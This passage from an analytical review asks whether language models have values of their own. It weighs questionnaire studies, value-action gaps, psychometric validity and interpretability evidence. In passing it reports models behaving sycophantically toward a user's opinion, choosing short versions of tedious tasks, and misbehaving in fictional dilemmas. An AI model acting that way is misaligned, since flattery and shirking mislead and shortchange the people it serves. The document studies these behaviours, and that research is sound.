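| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 |

Four models did about as well with the ratings as with the value prompt, and three lost most of the match. Model size does not explain the difference, since the largest model is one of those three. Qwen's result may be less reliable, because its average with the value prompt is 68.0 in the main results but 56.4 here, while most other models' averages are nearly the same in both.

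This is good evidence that the four successful models can use a person's answers on one questionnaire to predict that person's answers on another, but it is not evidence about action. A novelist who understood people well could fill in both questionnaires for a character, and the answers would agree. Agreement between two role-played questionnaires supports the use Yehudai and colleagues have in mind, simulating psychological studies, because many of those studies consist of questionnaires. The agreement would count as evidence about what a model does only if separate evidence showed that the model's answers in a role match its actions in that role.

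### How well do people's values predict what they do?

People do not always act on their values either, so a model's behaviour should not have to match its questionnaire answers perfectly. The link between people's values and their behaviour looks stronger or weaker depending on what researchers count as behaviour.

Values are most strongly linked to behaviour when the behaviour is averaged over many everyday acts. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, a study of young people's substance use, summarises work by Anat Bardi and Schwartz with undergraduates. Hedonism, stimulation and tradition correlated above 0.62 with combined measures of the matching behaviours. Most of these measures were self-reports, but the links remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour instead. No study of a role-playing model has an equivalent check, because nobody has observed the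 character in everyday life.

Individual values match their expected behaviours less consistently. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of the 19 values correlated most strongly with the behaviours that should express them. Benevolence-caring and personal security each correlated more strongly with the behaviours of a neighbouring value than with its own.

Specific situations weaken the link further. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and answers to concrete dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted people's priorities in the dilemmas, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. One would expect this if each situation adds its own pressures, which cancel out only when researchers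 average over many situations.

### Choosing between described actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares people and models on the same questionnaire and the same decisions. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 Americans completed the PVQ-40 and then chose among four actions at a time. The researchers compared each respondent's questionnaire profile with how often that respondent chose each value's action.

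The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in a profile, this difference is too small to be meaningful, so the models were about as inconsistent as the people.

The decisions themselves are harder to interpret. Every pair of models made almost the same choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the models' average correlated with the people's average at 0.99. The researchers see this as a sign that training has given all models the same values, but the models may simply have picked the most sensible option. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that their son will meet the father's new girlfriend. The parent can insist on being consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to clarify what the two had agreed, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Proposing a meeting is good advice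 whatever one's values. If one option is usually more sensible than the others, models and people will both choose it, and their choices will reveal little about their values.

The same study gave four of the models something close to a value prompt. When asked to pick the action that best reflects a given value, they chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they did slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. The researchers call this decline in accuracy "role-play resistance". But someone who values achievement would not choose the most ambitious option in every situation, so a small drop could equally mean better role-play. A stated value has a very strong effect on choices when each option openly expresses a value.

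Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for contradictions between a model's stated values and the actions it chooses. They created settings by combining 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and used 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as loyalty and social power. In each setting, the model rated its agreement with a value and, separately, chose between two first-person descriptions of an action, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

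The stated value and the choice disagreed in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues call the gaps substantial and report low F1 scores, from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Their F1 score concentrates on the values that a model rejects:

F1 = 2n / (2n + m)

Here n is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and m is the number of mismatches. The many cases in which the model accepted a value both times do not count. The researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

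Calculated from the printed counts, the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's stated values and its choices was about 85%, compared with roughly 71% if the two had been unrelated. That is nearly halfway from chance to perfect consistency. GPT-3.5 did little better than chance because it chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time, even for values it had just rejected.

Some of the mismatches may come from how the actions are described. In one example, a model rejects social power at work but chooses an action in which someone makes decisions for their team, delegates tasks and keeps everyone to a timeline. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but many people who dislike power over others would consider the action ordinary management. Annotators from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the generated actions and judged 88% of them correct. A 12% error rate could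 produce a good part of the observed gap.

### Realistic conversations

Both studies assume that an action written to express a value appeals to people who hold it. Han, Choi and colleagues tested that assumption before building *Value Portrait*. They showed people texts from two existing datasets, asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with the same people's value scores. The comparison supported the original value labels for only 5% of the texts from one dataset and 10% from the other.

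They therefore used people's ratings to link their own items to values. On average, 46 people rated each of 520 replies to 104 real questions, which came from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column. A reply counted as measuring a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3, in either direction, with the raters' scores on that value. This gave 549 links between replies and values.

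The method is sound, but the sample for each reply is small. With 46 people, about 4% of the 5,200 combinations of reply and value, or roughly 220, would pass the threshold by chance. A considerable share of the 549 links could therefore be noise, although averaging over many replies reduces the effect of that noise on a model's score.

Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored high, and tradition, power and achievement scored low. Apart from the high score for security, this is broadly the profile that models give on the PVQ. In *Value Portrait*, though, the models only rated replies, on the same six-point scale as the questionnaire, and did not write them. The test is therefore still a self-report, with more realistic content.

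In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues changed the form and kept the situations the same. They used 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of open-weight models, and obtained responses in four ways:

- **Separate ratings:** the model rates one prepared response at a time for similarity to its own thoughts.
- **Forced choices:** it chooses between two prepared responses, which it sees in both orders.
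- **Free answers:** it writes what should be done and why, without seeing any options.
- **Own answer against prepared ones:** it chooses between its earlier free answer and a prepared response, again in both orders.

The ranking of values changed with the method. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the separate ratings, self-direction and conformity in the forced choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Power came last in both the choices and the free answers. For a typical model, the rankings from ratings and choices correlated at 0.73, those from choices and free answers at 0.50, and those from ratings and free answers at 0.43.

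The models also completed the PVQ-40, but its ranking had almost no relation to the one from free answers, with a correlation of 0.037 across the 14 configurations that allowed the comparison. The scoring may be part of the reason. A program inferred values from the text of the prepared responses and the free answers, while the PVQ has its own scoring rules. The program found no value in 47% of the free answers, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which values such answers contained. But the free-answer scores still correlated at 0.43 with the separate ratings, so their noise cannot fully explain the near-zero correlation with the questionnaire. The PVQ also covers life in general, while the situations present particular problems, a difference that weakens the link in people too.

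The models were more consistent at the level of individual responses. In the ten configurations that met all the study's criteria, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared ones. That could show continuity, or it may be because a full answer written for the situation is better than a short prepared one. Having models choose between their own free answer and another model's would separate the two explanations.

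### Tasks the model has to carry out

The clearest cases of self-reports not matching behaviour come from studies that compare a model's self-reports with its performance on a task. These studies measure personality or intentions rather than Schwartz's values, so they bear on value questionnaires only by analogy.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model decided how many cards to turn over and was penalised for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social stereotypes and whether the model's stated confidence was accurate and consistent.

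About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3-235B clearly beat chance, at 82%.

Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-reported agreeableness so much that it was easy to tell from the questionnaire which runs had received the instruction. It was mostly not possible to tell from the model's sycophancy. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed questionnaire answers but not the risks taken in the card game. Value prompts may also affect behaviour less than answers, since their clearest effects are on questionnaires too.

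The test was a hard one, though, because even in people, broad personality traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. Intentions about a particular behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the exact task that followed, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether self-reports and behaviour rose and fell together. The last two columns of the table show how well self-reports in one of the two set-ups correlated with self-reports in the other, and the same for behaviour.

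| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link in separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, questionnaire answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive relationship when the researchers pooled the tasks. For implicit bias, stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers throughout.

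Much of the collapse comes from the low repeatability of the behaviour (last column), since no questionnaire can predict behaviour that does not repeat. As a rule of thumb, the highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That limit is about zero for sycophancy and √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, for honesty, where the observed correlation was 0.53. The models' self-reports about honesty therefore predicted their behaviour nearly as well as they could, given how much the behaviour varied. These limits are rough because the repeat measurements came from two different set-ups.

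Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 detailed character descriptions, which might have given each run a more stable identity. The self-reports became more consistent in 75% of model-task combinations. But none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it, and for honesty the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

These results seem to conflict with *Knowing But Not Doing*, where telling a model to hold a value changed its choices almost every time. The results probably differ because some tasks make the trait more obvious than others. A model told to act as someone who values power can recognise the option about taking control from its wording. Card games and repeated moral dilemmas don't label their options this way. The five questionnaires that Yehudai and colleagues used are much closer to the labelled options, so their scores probably overstate how much a value prompt would change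 behaviour in ordinary work.

The use of human concepts in questionnaires does not fully explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested detail. Self-reports still did not track behaviour, except for verbosity.

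Models can also show different values when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, than when they answer questions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) turned the same items into multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, and four models, including GPT-5.4, showed clearly different value profiles in the two formats. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from a model's decisions under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than the preferences it stated. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave choices consequences by requiring 20 models to perform the tasks they picked. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

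## What could show that a model has values of its own?

The same model answers the questionnaire as an ambitious person might if told to value power, and as a kind person might if told to value benevolence. Neither set of answers shows what the model itself values, if it values anything.

The answer depends on what "having a value" means. A model could have values in Schwartz's sense if lasting priorities guided its behaviour in many different situations, whether or not it felt anything. Questionnaires and behavioural tests could provide evidence of such priorities, but they cannot show whether a model feels anything.

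### From a circle to a motive

The maps from value-prompted models invite a simple argument:

1. In people, the circle of values reflects conflicts between motives.
2. Models with value prompts produce the same circle.
3. Therefore, those models have conflicting motives too.

Psychologists usually explain the circle of values in people by their motives. Rozen and colleagues describe it as a result of people's wish to keep their motivations consistent. The evidence for this is fairly good, although the wording of the items probably contributes to the circle. Both central studies support the claim that prompted models produce the circle too. This does not show that models have values of their own, because something other than motives could produce the circle in a model. A model only has to give lower ratings to items that are further around the circle from the value named in the prompt, and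 it might do this by comparing the meaning of the prompt with the meaning of the items.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, makes the problem precise:

odds after = odds before × P(circle | motives) / P(circle | no motives)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has motives. They expect to see the circle with probability 0.95 if it does, and 0.85 if it only knows which values go together. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.12, so seeing the circle raises the chance that the model has motives from 10% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio stays close to 1 whenever knowledge alone makes the circle likely.

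The argument also moves from the circle, which is a pattern across runs with different prompts, to a claim about the network's own motives. If the answers prompted for power were evidence of a real motive, the answers prompted for benevolence would be too, and a single network would have ten conflicting sets of priorities at once. It is much more natural to read each set of answers as a description of the character in the prompt.

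The prompt names one value and the model supplies the other eighteen, so the network must at least contain information about which values go together and apply it fairly consistently across 57 items. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models have a "deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures". The circle supports "implicit understanding" in a modest sense, but not "deeper", since the model might produce it just by recognizing which sentences are alike. Understanding a value structure is also different from having one; for example, an anthropologist can predict how a devout villager will answer a questionnaire without sharing the villager's faith.

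Yehudai and colleagues say they make no claim about a model's internal psychological states. They describe its "values" as probabilistic patterns derived from data, and warn that users could mistake consistent answers for consciousness. They compare their goal of simulating psychological studies to simulating galaxies on a computer. The comparison is apt, because a simulation can be useful without containing the thing it simulates. Their phrase "coherent internal value structures" is easy to misread, but given the disclaimer, "internal" presumably means that the answers are consistent with one another.

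### Role, default character and network

Some of the disagreement about whether models have values comes from using "the model" for different things:

- **The role** is the person whom the prompt describes, such as someone who greatly values power. It lasts as long as the prompt influences the conversation.
- **The default character** is the way the model usually answers and acts when nobody gives it a role. Instruction tuning does much to shape it.
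- **The network** is the trained system that produces the default character and every role.

Prompting a model with a value changes the role it plays but not the network. The phrase "values of its own" best applies to the model's default character, because a prompted role gets its values from the prompt and the network can express almost any value.

The default character can be a poor guide to what the network can do. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centric answers even when they write in other languages. The answers became much more local when the prompt stated the cultural context, so the network already had knowledge that its default answers did not show.

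Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a language model resembles a superposition of perspectives rather than an individual. The model learns from texts written from countless perspectives, and every prompt brings out one of them, even if only through the prompt's language. The researchers compare the model to a quantum particle, which is in a superposition of several states until a measurement produces one. Other researchers had compared a model to an actor who picks a character, or to a whole population. Kovač and colleagues argue that a perspective is broader than a character, because a log file written by a machine also has a perspective.

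The experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023 and contexts unrelated to values. In one experiment, each PVQ item followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a genre of music, such as jazz or reggae. In another, the item appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. The researchers repeated every questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in random order. Changing the format significantly shifted the scores for all ten values, and changing the genre shifted all of them except power. Scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction were lower in the C++ format than in the chat format.

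These shifts were statistically significant but may have been small, and GPT-3.5 is by now a very old model. *Stick to your Role!*, a later study by the same group, found that the steadiest model kept a similar value profile from one topic to the next. So the superposition view describes the network well, but it does not rule out a default character. A model has to answer from some perspective even when nobody asks for a particular one, and if that perspective is nearly always the same, it is a lasting feature of the model.

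Kovač and colleagues also propose a measure, which they call controllability, of how easily a prompt can move a model towards a chosen perspective. They take the average score on the values the prompt targeted and subtract the average score on the other values. They compared controllability across 16 models. It measures the range of perspectives a network can express, so a highly controllable model could have a very steady default character or hardly any.

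### What makes a test valid?

A construct is an abstract attribute that a test aims to measure, such as intelligence or concern for security. On the traditional account, a test has construct validity if its scores relate to one another and to other measures as the theory of the construct predicts. The circle is evidence of this kind because Schwartz's theory predicts which values should correlate.

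Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set a stricter condition in *The concept of validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It is not enough for the scores to have the expected correlations. A watch that estimated heart rate from walking speed alone would agree with a real monitor on most days, but it would not measure heart rate, because its reading would not change if the wearer's heart raced while they sat still. On this view, researchers have to explain how the attribute leads to the answers.

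In a simulated population, every run uses the same network, so any values built into the network stay constant and cannot explain why the runs differ. The prompt varies between runs. The questionnaire may therefore be a valid test of which value the prompt assigned to the role, but under this condition the circle of values found across those runs does not measure the model's own values.

Built-in values could still affect how far each prompt moves the scores. For example, if a model has a strong default aversion to power, a prompt to play a power-loving person might raise its power score less than it would in other models. Detecting this would require comparing models with different default priorities.

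In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn against a related step, inferring causes within one person from differences between people. Suppose 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence solve a puzzle. Each of them may have a 70% chance of solving it, or 70% may always solve it while the rest never do. A single round of testing would give the same result either way. To find out which is true, researchers would have to test the same person repeatedly and erase their memory of the puzzle between tests.

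Borsboom (2015) reports a reply from a critic, Weinberger, that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one of its members. Whoever is right about people, researchers can run an experiment on a language model that they can't run on a person. Each run starts without memory of the others, so they can change one thing and observe the effect on a single respondent. The studies with value prompts have in effect done this, and they found that the prompt caused the differences in the model's answers.

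The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* defines a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in the model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. This is reasonable, since a chatbot's behavior matters to its users whatever the cause. But a pattern of responses cannot cause those same responses, so a value score under this definition only summarizes how the model answered. Its usefulness depends on whether the same pattern appears outside the questionnaire. The review also leaves open whether a construct such as values means the same thing for a model as for a person.

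### Is a stable average enough?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 106 models and claim that language models have intrinsic values, which they define as the "latent and stable preference structure" in a model's subjective judgments. They argue that a model's answers "swing" from one run to the next but keep returning to the same centre, a tendency they call "rigidity". They take this centre to be the model's values.

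They first drew this conclusion from a task about emojis. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji belonged to a tweet, and answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the questions received inconsistent answers. The researchers compared how often a model repeated its most frequent answer with how often that answer was correct. The difference was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the models repeat their mistakes, but a model with no preferences would do the same if it overestimated how often people use the heart emoji.

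The survey provides better evidence because it covers many questions and situations. If a model's default character has values, its average answers across those situations should be stable. But any steady influence on the answers would also produce a stable average, including a habit of giving approved answers or a reluctance to claim human experiences, so other evidence is needed to identify the cause.

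The study's own attempts to change the models also weaken the case that their values are rigid. In two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, Zhang and colleagues classed six of the twenty value scores as too fixed to change with a prompt, requiring further training instead. When they repeated the test on a second dataset, a prompt alone was enough to change four of the six, the scores for power and stimulation in both models. It was again not enough to change the scores for tradition.

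A prompt that changes the values a model expresses undermines the argument that those values must be intrinsic because they resist prompts. The model could still have default values, because its default character returns in the next conversation.

### Many choices, one ranking

People with settled priorities make choices that are consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models for this consistency. The researchers assembled 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They sampled each choice independently, so a model could not see its earlier choices and use them to stay consistent.

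One test was to look for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Three such choices have eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. It was also lower in models that did better on a test of general knowledge.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

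P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 1, the figure drops to 76%. Utilities of this kind described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", beyond a repetition of biases in the training text.

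These results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently. The question about preferences names no role, so the ranking belongs to the default character and is more relevant to a model's own values than any circular value structure produced by value prompts.

It is less clear what the ranking measures. A chooser that scores every outcome and always picks the higher one will never produce a cycle, whatever the score represents. The score could be how pleasant the description sounds, or how many people would choose that outcome. Even a program that always picked the alphabetically first description would have coherent preferences. Larger models are presumably also better at judging what most people would want, so the improvement with size fits several explanations.

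How often a model chooses an outcome is also a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers it. A model that is almost indifferent between two outcomes but always leans the same way chooses as consistently as one with a strong preference. And preference cycles are easy to avoid if most of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in appeal. A harder test would use outcomes of similar appeal and describe some good outcomes in unpleasant-sounding terms.

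That a model learned its ranking from human text is not much of an objection, because people learn many of their values from others too. What matters more is whether the ranking guides what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, which proved the poorer guide to later actions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*

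### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for values in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein examined three open models' attention heads, the components that draw on information from other parts of the text. They found that political perspectives vary along straight lines in the activations and that similar perspectives lie close together. *Steering Geometry* reports a comparable arrangement for values.

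This is evidence that networks organise perspectives internally, and that the structure in their answers is not just an effect of how researchers score them. But the same network represents both liberal and conservative perspectives, so the arrangement cannot show which one the network favours. Even a model that ranks power last needs some representation of power to play a person who craves it.

A more informative experiment would first identify the internal activity that accompanies benevolence when a model plays a role, then check whether the same activity occurs during ordinary work without a role. Researchers would then suppress that activity. If the model's choices became less benevolent but its descriptions of benevolence stayed accurate, that would be good evidence that the activity reflects a priority and not just knowledge of the concept. If the descriptions also became less accurate,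 the activity might only represent the concept.

Such tests are difficult to interpret with present tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that a model's mechanisms have proved hard to explain completely. His team has had more success translating internal activity into text, but it does not yet consider these translations reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

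### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

If training gives a model a value and not just a set of approved answers, the effect should extend beyond the situations in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases similar to the test also improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits.

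A good test score can come from a narrow habit or a broader change, and we can only tell which by testing the model in new situations. Giving advice and acting well are quite different tasks, so the transfer between them suggests a broader change. But both tasks involve written ethical dilemmas, which the model may have learned to recognise and respond to as expected.

Lindsey is less optimistic about such training. He writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect depends on the kind of training. The default character may well combine a few priorities that apply widely with many habits that apply in particular settings.

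Mazeika and colleagues found a different kind of transfer when they changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. The model's political bias decreased, and the change extended to scenarios unlike those in the training data.

Even a value that carries over may not belong to a human-like structure. Zhang and colleagues tried to change one value at a time in their two small models, raising power or tradition and lowering stimulation or universalism. The chosen value moved, and the other nine changed little. The researchers count this lack of side effects as a success. According to Schwartz's theory, though, a person who comes to care more about power will tend to care more about achievement and less about universalism.

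This result conflicts with the wave that Rozen and colleagues found, in which neighbouring values rose together. Zhang and colleagues' doubtful value labels may explain the difference. It is also possible that the circle appears mainly when a prompt asks the model to be a certain kind of person, rather than whenever something changes one of its values.

Researchers could test directly whether a model has values of its own by training many copies of it, each on tasks that reward one of the ten values, while keeping questionnaires and the names of the values out of the training data. They would then give the copies unrelated tasks without any role and correlate the values across copies. Because the copies would differ in their lasting priorities, those priorities could cause the differences in behaviour, as Borsboom and his co-authors require. If copies trained on tradition also became more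 cautious and less interested in novelty, the circle would describe the default characters as well as the roles.

The table lists what each kind of evidence could establish if the results were clear.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A circle across value-prompted runs | The network has information about which values go together and can apply it to a role | Whether the model has any priorities outside the role |
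| A stable value profile without a role, across topics and formats | The default character answers in a steady way | Whether response habits explain the profile, and whether it guides actions |
| Forced choices that fit one ranking | The default character ranks described outcomes consistently | What the ranking measures, and whether it matters in other tasks |
| Value-related directions in the activations | The network represents values and how similar they are | Which values the default character favours |
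| Suppressing a direction changes choices but not knowledge | Part of the network's activity works as a priority | How widely that priority applies |
| A default profile that predicts actions in varied tasks | The model has values in the sense of lasting priorities that guide what it does | Whether they have a human-like structure |
| Training on one value changes behaviour in unrelated tasks | Training can create a general priority | Whether other values change with it |
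| A circle in the behaviour of copies trained on different values | The default characters' priorities have a human-like structure | Whether the model feels anything |
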